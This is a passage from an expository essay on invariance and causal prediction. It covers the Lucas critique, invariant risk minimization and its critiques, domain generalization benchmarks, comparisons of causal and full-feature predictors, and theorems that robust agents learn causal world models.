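If the tax has varied widely in the past, a government can learn this relation from its records of taxes and sales. The revenue is tq = 4t − t²/2, which is greatest at a tax of 4, when the monopolist sells 2 units and the government collects 8. The government can find this tax without knowing the demand curve or the cost of production.

To predict the effect of a price ceiling, the government needs to know more about the structure, for instance from records of prices. The same relation between tax and sales would hold if the price were 12 − q and the cost 4. With no tax, the monopolist sells 4 units in either case, but a ceiling of 5 would raise sales to 5 units in the original case and 7 in the new one.

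The relation between tax and sales is confluent because it combines demand, cost and the monopolist's pursuit of profit. It is still good enough for choosing a tax, since changing the tax affects none of the three. Economists therefore don't always need the most autonomous relations, only ones that are invariant under the particular change a government is considering.

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf apply similar reasoning to the Lucas critique in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (2023). They prove that, in a broad class of models, economists can predict the effects of a new policy rule without knowing the deep parameters. They can do this from estimated responses to policy shocks, which are departures from the existing rule. The method requires responses to immediate surprises and to news about departures planned for later.

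The inflation example shows why both are necessary. Suppose that the central bank controls inflation directly and that people believe what it announces. We know from past shocks that a surprise point of inflation raises output by 1, while a point announced a year or more ahead has no effect. If the bank permanently raises inflation from 2% to 5% without warning, the first year has 3 surprise points and every later year has 3 announced points. The predicted effect on output is therefore 3 × 1 = 3 in the first year and 3 × 0 = 0 in each later year, which is correct. An economist who treated every year of 5% inflation as a surprise would predict an effect of 3 every year and repeat the mistake that Lucas criticized.

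McKay and Wolf still have to assume that people's response to a given expected path of policy is invariant, whether the path comes from a one-off announcement or a permanent rule. This assumption fails in an earlier model by Lucas, from 1972, where producers see the price of their own product rise but cannot tell how much of the rise is general inflation. If general inflation and product-specific price changes both have variance 1, producers' best guess is that half of any rise is specific to their product. If a new rule raises the variance of inflation to 3, their best guess falls to a quarter, and they respond half as strongly to the same price rise. Responses estimated under the old rule would then be wrong for the new one.

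The method also assumes that effects are proportional, so that a change of 3 points has three times the effect of a change of 1. This is plausible for modest changes, but less so for changes large enough to alter how often firms set their prices. In principle, the method also needs responses to news about policy at every future date, but economists have reliable estimates for only a few kinds of shock. Tomás Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Counterfactuals*, fill the gaps with theoretical models that they fit to the measured responses. Predictions about policies close to those already tried depend mostly on the measured responses. Predictions about a long-lasting commitment on interest rates depend much more on the theoretical models, and so on whether their deep parameters would stay the same under the new policy.

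## Can invariant features be learned from raw data?

Economists mostly agree on what their variables are, such as prices, interest rates and output, even when they disagree about which relations between them will last. A photograph consists of hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel makes the animal in it a cow. Invariant causal prediction searches through sets of named variables, so it has nothing suitable to search in a photograph. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gave the first prominent answer to this problem by proposing to learn the variables and the invariant relation together.

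In their main example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand. A neural network can label nearly all of them correctly by the colour of the landscape, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other are standing on grass. The relation between grass and cows differs between the countries, while cows have the same shape in both. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the information about how the countries differ.

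Arjovsky and colleagues promote invariance as "the main feature of causation". They point out that the ideal gas law holds across experiments even though it is hard to say which of its variables causes which. In images, they expect causal relations to hold between the objects photographed, and they use stable correlations among pixels as a proxy for those relations. Their class of all environments includes every intervention that preserves the outcome's average response to its causal parents and keeps the outcome's noise within limits, so their view is close to Woodward's strong thesis.

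### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a predictor into a representation, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a prediction. IRM requires the same classifier to be the best possible for those features in every training environment.

The representation can combine inputs, which a search through sets of variables cannot do. In the earlier example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the environment sets a noise scale k. Suppose two instruments show only the sum X₁ + X₂ and the difference X₁ − X₂. The best weights for predicting Y from the two readings are ½ and 0 when k is 1, but ½ and −0.3 when k is 2. Neither reading alone has a stable relation to Y. But adding the two readings and halving gives X₁, and the slope of Y on X₁ is 1 for every k.

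Imposing the requirement exactly would mean solving one optimization problem inside another. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues choose the representation that minimizes the sum, over the training environments, of

error + λ × (slope of the error)²

The error is what ordinary training minimizes. The slope is the rate at which the error changes when someone multiplies every prediction by a number slightly above 1. If it is zero, a small rescaling of the predictions brings no improvement, so the fixed classifier "multiply by 1" already suits that environment. The number λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy. For k = 1 and k = 2, the terms for three rules are:

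| Prediction of Y | Errors | Squared slopes | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½X₁ + ½X₂ | 0.5 and 1.25 | 0 and 2.25 | 1.75 | 24.25 |
| X₁ | 1 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Always 0 | 2 and 8 | 0 and 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ordinary training corresponds to λ = 0 and favours the first rule, which relies partly on an effect of Y. With λ = 10, the causal rule has the lowest total of the three. The last rule also has no penalty, so its total is higher than the causal rule's only because its errors are larger.

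### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agreed with its label 75% of the time. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

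| Accuracy (%) | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data, and ordinary training relied on it. But a red digit's label can be predicted with 80% confidence in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is the best in both. IRM made the network depend much less on colour, and its accuracy came within about six percentage points of the network trained without colour.

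This clearly shows that a penalty can favour a stable feature that nobody has named. It is also an easy case, because the experimenters changed only one spurious predictor and changed it in training too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a third training environment, in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time, still left the methods much less accurate on these digits in the worst environment than in the typical one. Most of that difference disappeared when colour agreed only 20% of the time in the added environment, so that the networks saw the correlation reversed during training.

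### How many environments?

For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance across enough varied training environments carries over to all environments. The number of environments their proof requires grows with the number of inputs. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear representations, though they hoped that two environments would often be enough.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) separates the features behind an image into invariant ones, such as an animal's shape, and environmental ones, such as its background. In the linear case, IRM is guaranteed to find the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some mixture of environmental features looks invariant, and a predictor that uses it has lower error than the right one.

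A combination of spurious features can look invariant when there are few environments. Suppose that in one country, photographs of cows score 3 points higher than photographs of camels for greenness and 1 point higher for brightness. In another country the differences are 1 and 3, and nothing else varies. Neither feature is stable, but greenness plus brightness is 4 points higher for cows in both countries, so the same classifier based on the total is best in both. In a third country with differences of 1 and 1, the total would be only 2 points higher, which would show that it is spurious. Each new environment adds one equation that a spurious mixture must satisfy, but a real photograph may have thousands of environmental features, so ruling out every such mixture may take many environments.

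In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all the features everywhere else. Almost no training data lie in the second region, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every input lies in that second region, so the predictor behaves as if IRM had never been applied and gets almost everything wrong if the spurious correlations are reversed.

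Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting. They prove that the penalty fails to rule out a bad predictor, but not that training will find one. Training did not find one on the coloured digits, where the test images had the same shapes and colours as the training images in different combinations. But people use IRM because they want a guarantee about unfamiliar environments, and the proof shows that they don't have one.

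*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) identifies a further weakness in the practical version of IRM. The penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would improve them, so the method can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems modelled on IRM's own examples. It can perform worse in new environments than ordinary training does, and its results are very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

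### Ordinary training as a rival

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, helped to produce the most damaging evidence. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight special methods, and put the same effort into tuning each method. In each test, they held one environment back from training.

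When each method's settings were chosen by its accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. Most of IRM's deficit came from one collection, DomainNet. Without it, the averages would be 71.3% for ordinary training and 71.1% for IRM. IRM therefore nearly matched ordinary training on average across the other collections, but it was supposed to do much better.

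On the coloured digits, IRM's advantage vanished too. Averaged over all three choices of test environment, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. This happened because the settings were chosen using spare images from the training environments, where relying on colour improves accuracy, so the settings chosen tended to be those at which IRM's penalty had the least effect. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings with images from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. But someone who could collect labelled images from the new environment would have little need for a method designed to work without them. Even with settings chosen on test images, IRM averaged nearly two points below ordinary training on the other six collections.

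Other ways of learning invariance have had similar trouble. *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) compares ordinary training to studying two second-hand chess books, one with arrows marking the best moves and the other with handwritten solutions. A reader could solve every puzzle by following the arrows and notes, without learning chess. The paper's method, the AND-mask, changes a network's weight only if training on enough of the environments would move it in the same direction. If two environments would increase the weight and two would decrease it, it stays the same. The method did well on an artificial task and on new levels of a video game. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports poor results on DomainBed's real-image datasets for the AND-mask, IRM and a variant of IRM that penalizes differences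 in error between environments. Its own method beats ordinary training on all of these datasets, though again with settings chosen on data like the test data.

Defenders of IRM can reply that these were the wrong tests. In DomainBed's datasets other than the coloured digits, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably not how the picture determines the label. Arjovsky and colleagues had already said that ordinary training has a good chance of success when people label what they see, because the same picture then gets the same label everywhere. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also wonder why anyone should expect a network to recognize cartoons after seeing only photographs, when collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier. Arjovsky (2019) adds in his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that no method can work for every shift, so each is only as good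 as its assumptions about the task. These points are reasonable, but they make IRM a remedy for particular problems rather than a general one, and its users have to know when they have such a problem.

### When invariance is not enough

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues tried to identify those problems. They distinguish between tasks where the invariant features contain all the image's information about the label and tasks where a spurious feature adds information. The coloured digits are of the second kind only because some labels were flipped and the colours followed the labels after flipping. They cite earlier experiments in which IRM beat ordinary training by 50 points when the labels were noisy but had no advantage when they were not.

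The trouble with clean labels is that too many classifiers are perfect. Let shape be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let background be 1 for grass and −1 for sand. Consider a classifier that answers "cow" whenever

3 × shape + 2 × background

is positive. It labels every training picture correctly, because the shape always outweighs the background. This is true in every environment, however often cows stand on grass, so the classifier meets IRM's requirement and adding environments of this kind doesn't help. On unusually lush grass, where the background scores 2, a camel gets −3 + 4 = 1 and the classifier calls it a cow.

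Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that retains the least information while still predicting well. The score above takes four values (5, 1, −1 and −5) and shape alone takes only two, so the bottleneck favours shape. In practice, they implement this by penalising the variance of the network's output. The bottleneck can't replace invariance, because when labels are noisy a spurious feature may be both simpler and more accurate than the invariant ones.

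Their results mostly fit this analysis. In one artificial task with fully informative features, ordinary training had an error rate of 42% and IRM had 45%, and adding the bottleneck to either method reduced the error to zero. But in another task all four methods had error rates of 48% or 49%, while a network trained without the spurious correlations had 1%. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that if the invariant features separate the training classes with a gap between them, no algorithm can guarantee the right answer for new cases that fall inside the gap, since nothing in the data shows where the boundary lies.

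### Large pretrained models

Most networks are now pretrained on huge collections of images or text, which makes results on the older benchmarks hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that DomainBed's protocol has no clear rule for pretrained networks, so information about the supposedly unseen environment may leak in. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, is highly accurate on the standard benchmarks without training on them. The environments in each benchmark are also rather similar to one another. CLIP's high accuracy could mean that it has learned invariant features or that its pretraining data already included many cartoons and sketches.

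Harder tests suggest that pretraining has not removed the problem. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets including satellite images and tissue samples, revealed large losses of accuracy even for methods that excel on artificial shifts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) finds the same kind of failure in text, in classifiers that use language models to detect malicious prompts. For one based on Llama 3.1, the gap on datasets left out of training was 8.4 percentage points. Seven standard remedies, not including IRM, changed accuracy on unseen datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points. The likely reason is that the signals identifying a dataset overlap with those identifying a malicious prompt, so removing the former damages the latter.

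Success on one new dataset may not reliably predict success on the next, either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compares language models' results on several test sets with different shifts, after controlling for performance on familiar data. Results were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern differed between models. If the only difference were how invariant the learned features were, results on all the test sets should have risen and fallen together.

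Training on varied examples can help where special penalties have not. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on pictures containing many kinds of spurious correlation, without using environment labels. As the number of these pictures increased, the models did better on kinds of spurious correlation they had not seen but worse on ordinary pictures. This would be expected if they had stopped using shortcuts that normally work.

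### Which invariance?

Theorists have recently re-examined IRM's assumption that the stable quantity is the probability of the label given the features. Behnam and Wang (2026) argue in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* that different causal structures call for incompatible kinds of invariance. For example, a doctor may want to predict a disease from a symptom, which is an effect of the disease. Suppose that 80% of people with the disease have a cough and 20% of people without it do. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, 80% of those who cough have it. In a clinic where a fifth of the patients have it, only 50% of those who cough do. IRM would therefore count the cough as a spurious predictor. But the probability of a cough given the disease is the same in both clinics, so a doctor who knows how common the disease is can still use the cough to predict it.

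Behnam and Wang's method measures how badly a representation violates each of three kinds of invariance and gives the most weight to the kind the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. They report that it outperforms methods committed to one kind of invariance on the coloured digits and achieves the best accuracy so far on three of DomainBed's collections. The method requires less causal knowledge than choosing an invariance by hand, but it still assumes that the data follow one of three causal structures and that the environments differ in enough ways to tell those structures apart.

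The choice of environments is harder to automate. Lopez-Paz, defending IRM seven years after he helped invent it, concedes that the problem is underspecified because learners see only some of the environments and only finitely many examples from each. He still wants to extend the idea to language models. If the largest source in a model's training data repeatedly named Berlin as the capital of France, the model would learn the error, but checking the claim across newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers would expose it. This check works as long as the sources are independent, but a mistake they all copied from one news agency would pass it, just as the barometer did in the ten towns.

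Text rarely comes divided into useful environments, so Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, construct their own as sets of reasoning problems that share a logical structure. But whoever constructs such a set must first decide which parts of a problem are its logic and which are only wording, and that distinction is much of what the network was supposed to learn from the raw data.

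## Do causal predictors do better on new populations?

The variables in a census or a set of hospital records are already named, so a forecaster doesn't have to extract them from pixels. She can keep the ones that cause the outcome and drop the rest. Dropping them loses information, and researchers disagree about whether that loss is worth accepting when she applies the model to a new hospital, region or year.

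### The worst-case argument

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a theorem that supports using an outcome's causes to predict it. A set of predictors is invariant if the outcome has the same distribution for given values of those predictors in every population. The outcome's causal parents are such a set when no shift intervenes on the outcome. Across all populations that share this conditional distribution, however much they differ in other ways, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the regression on the invariant set.

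The reasoning is short when there is one parent, X, and

Y = aX + e

where e is independent of X and has variance σ². Predicting aX then gives an average squared error of σ² in every one of these populations. Suppose a rival rule also uses another variable, Z. In one of the populations, a random number generator sets Z, so Z carries no information about Y. No rule can have an error below σ² there, so the rival's worst case is at least as bad as that of aX.

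The error stays at σ² only if the equation for Y is the same in the new population. Researchers can check this across the populations they have but not for one they haven't seen, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no useful guarantee is possible without some untestable assumption of this kind. The error also depends on e containing no hidden cause correlated with X. The causal predictor's advantage over rival rules depends on there being a population in which Z is useless. If Z predicts Y well in every population, a rule that uses it may have a lower error in all of them. The assumption that the equation is linear matters when X falls outside the range of the training data. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows that predictions there need strong assumptions about the shape of the relation.

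The theorem applies to every invariant set but, as *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) points out, doesn't help choose between them. If only barometers ever change, the empty set is invariant, and the theorem makes the plain average the safest prediction. But this is across all populations with the same distribution of storms, including some where air pressure is unrelated to storms. A forecaster who doesn't expect to meet those populations should use air pressure. Under some conditions, the safest choice is a "stable blanket", which can include variables other than the outcome's parents if the shifts don't change their relation to the outcome. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) defends the stronger claim that any rule using non-causal features must fail somewhere, but its proof assumes that whatever is invariant is causal.

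### When a barometer is worth using

Suppose now that nobody measures the air pressure, so the forecaster has only the barometer. The table repeats the average squared errors of the rule "storm equals dial" and of the plain average, this time including σ², the variance of e. It also adds a compromise with a slope of ½. In the last column, someone sets the dial at random with variance 2.

| Slope on the dial | Dial works | Dial set at random |
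|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + σ² | 6 + σ² |
| ½ | 2.5 + σ² | 4.5 + σ² |
| 0 (plain average) | 4 + σ² | 4 + σ² |

If the dial fails in a proportion p of cases, a slope of 1 gives an average error of 2 + 4p + σ². This is below 4 + σ², the error without the barometer, when p is less than ½. A forecaster who knows p can do better with a slope of 1 − p, which gives an error of 4 − 2(1 − p)² + σ². With this slope, even a barometer that fails half the time reduces the error to 3.5 + σ².

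The best rule is different when the goal is to minimize the worst-case error. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal rule does this if at least one possible intervention breaks the link between the predictors and the hidden causes. Setting the dial at random is such an intervention. The dial has no effect on storms, so the causal rule is to ignore it. This holds however unlikely the intervention is, because the worst-case error doesn't depend on probabilities.

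How a predictor fails also matters. If a faulty dial shows a rise whenever the pressure drops, the error with a slope of 1 is 10 + σ², and this rule beats the plain average only if such faults occur less than a quarter of the time. Similarly, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues consider an effect of the outcome whose strength varies at random between populations. If the strength averages zero, a regression that includes this effect does worse on average in new populations than a regression on the causes alone. If the average is not zero, their proof holds only if the strength varies enough. A spurious predictor that usually works in the same direction may therefore be worth keeping.

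### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared causal and non-causal predictors on 16 tasks using tables of data about people. The tasks included predicting diabetes, income, unemployment, voting and deaths in hospital. Each dataset covered several populations, such as racial groups for diabetes. Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and tested them on people from the training populations and from a population left out of training.

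They chose the causal features by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. For diabetes, these were sex, education, marital status and having been a smoker. A wider "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also result from insulin treatment. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as anti-causal, meaning they were treated as effects of diabetes.

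| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training populations and the new one, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came next. In seven tasks, models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

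In seven tasks, causal predictors lost significantly more accuracy than models with all the features when moved to the new population. They lost less only for hospital mortality, where the causal model gave every patient the same prediction. Nastl and Hardt also identified features that were effects of the outcome in five tasks, and adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population in all five.

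Methods that look for causes or invariance did no better. In the eight tasks that allowed the comparison, invariant risk minimization and four related methods never improved on a standard model with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causal parents in only one of six tasks. Another discovery algorithm listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

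Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random sets of features for each task. Only a few did significantly better than the full set, all in a task of predicting whether pupils would answer a question correctly. Each of these sets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. That skill clearly affects whether a pupil gets the answer right, so dropping a cause helped in this case.

There is a simple explanation for why models that use all the available features, not just the causal ones, can do well on new populations. Suppose two populations differ only in how common each combination of features is. The best prediction for each combination is then the same in both, so a model that has learned it in one population can use it in the other. This explanation does not cover shifts in which the outcome becomes more or less common among people with the same features, as when patients with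 the same symptoms are less likely to have a disease at one clinic than at another.

### Was it a fair test?

Nastl and Hardt say their results do not contradict the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined the original plots for income, public health insurance and voting, three tasks with especially large gaps between causal and full models. They found that many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations, whereas for many non-causal features this relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden causes.

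This is a good reason not to treat the study as a test of the theorem. The causal sets were also chosen so cautiously that they probably left out many real causes. But anyone applying the theorem to such data has to choose the causes in much the same way, from published research and judgment. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that the study should have checked each feature's stability before including it. That would have tested whether stable predictors generalize well, which nobody doubts, rather than whether causal ones do.

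They also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, b is a list of weights and the noise has variance 1. Training uses s = 1. If b · r has variance v and is independent of x, a model with all the features has an error of 1 in a new population where s is still 1, and one with x alone has an error of 1 + v. If s changes to −1, the errors are 1 + 4v and 1 + v. The arithmetic is right, but read as a structural equation, this makes r a cause of y whose effect has reversed. The simulation shows the danger of relying on unstable features, whether or not they are causes.

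Another reply is that the shifts were too mild. Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that causal features can do better on a benchmark only if the spurious correlations reverse outside the training data or become much weaker relative to the noise. On benchmarks that meet this condition, accuracy in the training population does not reliably predict accuracy elsewhere. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features also did better only after a strong shift.

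The two sides therefore agree on most of the theory and differ over which shifts to expect. If ordinary differences between regions or groups of people are usually mild, that is a reason to use all the features for ordinary purposes. Nastl and Hardt think causal methods look more promising for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and deaths in hospital after a change of records system. In both tasks, a specific change could break a useful correlation. For instance, if hospitals treat patients with asthma more intensively, asthma may look protective in hospital records but be dangerous at home.

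### Hidden causes and their stand-ins

Unrecorded humidity made the slope of storms on air pressure differ between environments because humidity affected both pressure and storms. A hidden cause can also make such a relation differ between populations without affecting the observed cause. Suppose 10% of smokers who have never worked with asbestos get a lung disease, and 50% of those who have. Then 14% of smokers get the disease in a town where a tenth of them have worked with asbestos, and 30% in a town where half have. Smoking and asbestos have the same effects in both towns, but someone with no record of asbestos exposure would see smokers' risk change from one town to the other.

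Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, argue that this is why causal predictors so often disappoint. Other variables can serve as proxies for the hidden cause, meaning that they carry information about it. In their main example, C₁ is a hidden cause of Y, C₂ is an observed one, and X is a proxy:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The two causes and two noise terms are all independent, each with variance 1. A forecaster who uses C₂ alone has an error of 2, half of it from C₁. Using X as well helps estimate C₁, because X plus C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, and the best guess at C₁ is half that sum. This lowers the error to 1.5. The table shows how the same two rules perform in new environments.

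| Change in the new environment | Error with C₂ alone | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average of C₁ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Variance of C₁ rises by 4 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Variance of the noise in X rises by 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

The proxy protects predictions well when the hidden cause shifts and harms them only when something disturbs the proxy itself. Zuo and Wang's method is meant to distinguish these situations before the outcomes in the new environment are known. It fits one regression for each set of predictors, using all the training data, and then learns how the best set depends on an environment's variances and correlations. In a new environment, it measures the variances and correlations and uses them to pick a set. A change in the average of X, for instance, might suggest that C₁ has shifted and that X is still worth using.

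Some shifts cannot be distinguished this way. In the last two rows of the table, the variance of X rises from 3 to 7 and its covariance with C₂ stays at −1. If all the variables are normally distributed, the predictors have the same distribution in both environments, even though X should be used as a predictor in only one of them. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of the predictors is enough in such cases. Their method also needs training environments in which some proxies have already failed. It did better than fixed choices of predictors in simulations and two applications, but its gains in predicting income from census data were small.

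### Between ordinary and causal regression

A forecaster can also keep a doubtful predictor and give it less weight. Using a penalty to shrink weights is called regularization, and *Causal Regularization* (2019) recommended using more of it for a causal model than for prediction alone. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that compares two environments and, unlike anchor regression, does not need a measured variable that accounts for the difference between them.

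With a single predictor that averages zero, the method first calculates a limiting slope:

(change in covariance with the outcome) / (change in the predictor's variance)

The method then minimizes the average error in the two environments plus a penalty, weighted by γ, for departing from the limiting slope. At γ = 0, this is ordinary regression on the combined data, and as γ grows, the slope approaches the limit.

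Suppose the two environments have the good barometer and the poorer one. The dial's covariance with storms is 2 in both, while its variance rises from 2 to 4, so the limiting slope is 0/2 = 0. For a slope of b, the quantity to minimize is

4 − 4b + 3b² + γb² + σ²

and the minimum is at b = 2/(3 + γ). Ordinary regression gives ⅔, and γ = 1 gives ½. Berarducci and colleagues prove that this quantity is exactly the worst-case error over a class of populations that expands with γ. With γ = 1, the class includes barometers whose errors have a variance of up to 3, and the worst-case error is 3 + σ², better than the plain average. But on a barometer whose errors have variance 11, the same rule has an error of 5 + σ², and the forecaster would have done better to ignore the dial. Christiansen and colleagues give a general warning of this kind. A rule that is safest for one class of shifts can do worse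 than the causal rule when the real shifts fall outside it.

The limiting slope need not be causal. Suppose the second environment is the exposed coast, with a good barometer and more variable air pressure. The covariance rises from 2 to 8 and the variance from 2 to 5, so the limiting slope is 6/3 = 2. Predicting S as twice the drop on the dial gives an error of 4 + σ² in both places, because S − 2B = e − 2u and the air pressure cancels out. This rule is completely robust to changes in the weather, but it is by far the worst rule if someone sets the dial at random, when its error is 12 + σ². Berarducci and colleagues treat robustness and causality as separate goals. In their framework, the limit is causal only under further conditions. One of these fails here because the hidden pressure's covariance with the dial differs between the environments.

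Such compromises matter most when nobody knows the outcomes in the new population. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that with enough labelled cases from that population, no method can beat training on those cases alone.

### What a robust agent must have learned

The worst-case theorem shows that causal knowledge is sufficient for a kind of robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that this knowledge is also necessary if the robustness is broad enough. In their set-up, an agent makes one decision to maximise utility, a measurable benefit. Its regret is how far its average utility falls below the best possible average. The shifts are interventions that change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as fixing it or adding a constant, and random mixtures of these interventions.

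If the agent makes the best decision after every such shift, an observer could use its decisions alone to work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent cannot see. If the agent's regret is small, the observer can recover an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, but may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret.

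The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the idea informally. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent has to account for how causes affect that outcome, what affects those causes, and so on.

A skipper's choices show how an observer could work out the numbers. Suppose she gains 1 by sailing in calm weather, loses 1 by sailing in a storm and gets 0 by staying in port. She should sail if the chance of a storm is below ½. Someone tells her that the air pressure will be forced low with probability q, and that otherwise there will be no storm. If she stops sailing when q passes ⅝, the overall chance of a storm at that point must be ½, so the chance of a storm at low pressure is ½ ÷ ⅝ = 0.8. If she cannot see the barometer, forcing its dial low or high should not change her choices, and the observer can infer that the dial does not affect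 storms.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment. This is true of a forecast but not of most things a robot does.
- The best decision depends on the environment. Otherwise the agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
- The probabilities are not finely tuned. If a variable changes only the spread of an outcome, for example, and the utility depends only on its average, no decision will reveal that variable's influence.
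- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, not just on a few of them.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it would also need if nobody told it.

The fourth assumption explains why the theorem is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results. Their models had to handle a few naturally occurring shifts, and a model can do that with stable correlations. Similarly, a float valve keeps a tank at a steady depth through any gradual change in the drain, though it would be strange to say it has a causal model of the tank. But the valve would fail if someone reversed the linkage between the float and the tap.

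Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that its decisions, taken across all the shifts, contain the same information as one. A huge table listing the right decision for every shift would meet this standard. The theorem does not imply that the agent represents causes in any recognizable form, or that ordinary training could produce such an agent. It does limit what training can achieve. If a disease causes a symptom, records of how often the two occur together do not generally show which causes which, so an agent trained on those records alone could not be relied on to adapt both to a change in the disease and to a change in the symptom.

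*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent pursuing many different goals in one environment must have learned how its actions change that environment if it succeeds at goals that take many steps. An agent concerned only with the next step need not have learned this. Together with the 2024 theorem, this implies that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

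*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that the agent do well on average, and allows it to choose at random. In the proof, the agent bets on whether an action, tried n times, will produce a certain result more than k times. An agent that bets well for most values of k must have a good estimate of the result's probability, and the estimate must improve as n grows. With a single trial, the agent needs to know only whether the result is more likely than not.

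Even perfect knowledge of this kind does not answer some causal questions. Suppose half of patients recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and harm an equal number. Nayebi proves that an agent's success does not in general show which is true, because the agent's decisions depend only on the probabilities after each action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred. The agent then has only its own history as evidence, so whatever it knows about its present environment must be in its memory.

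## Do people judge causes by their stability?

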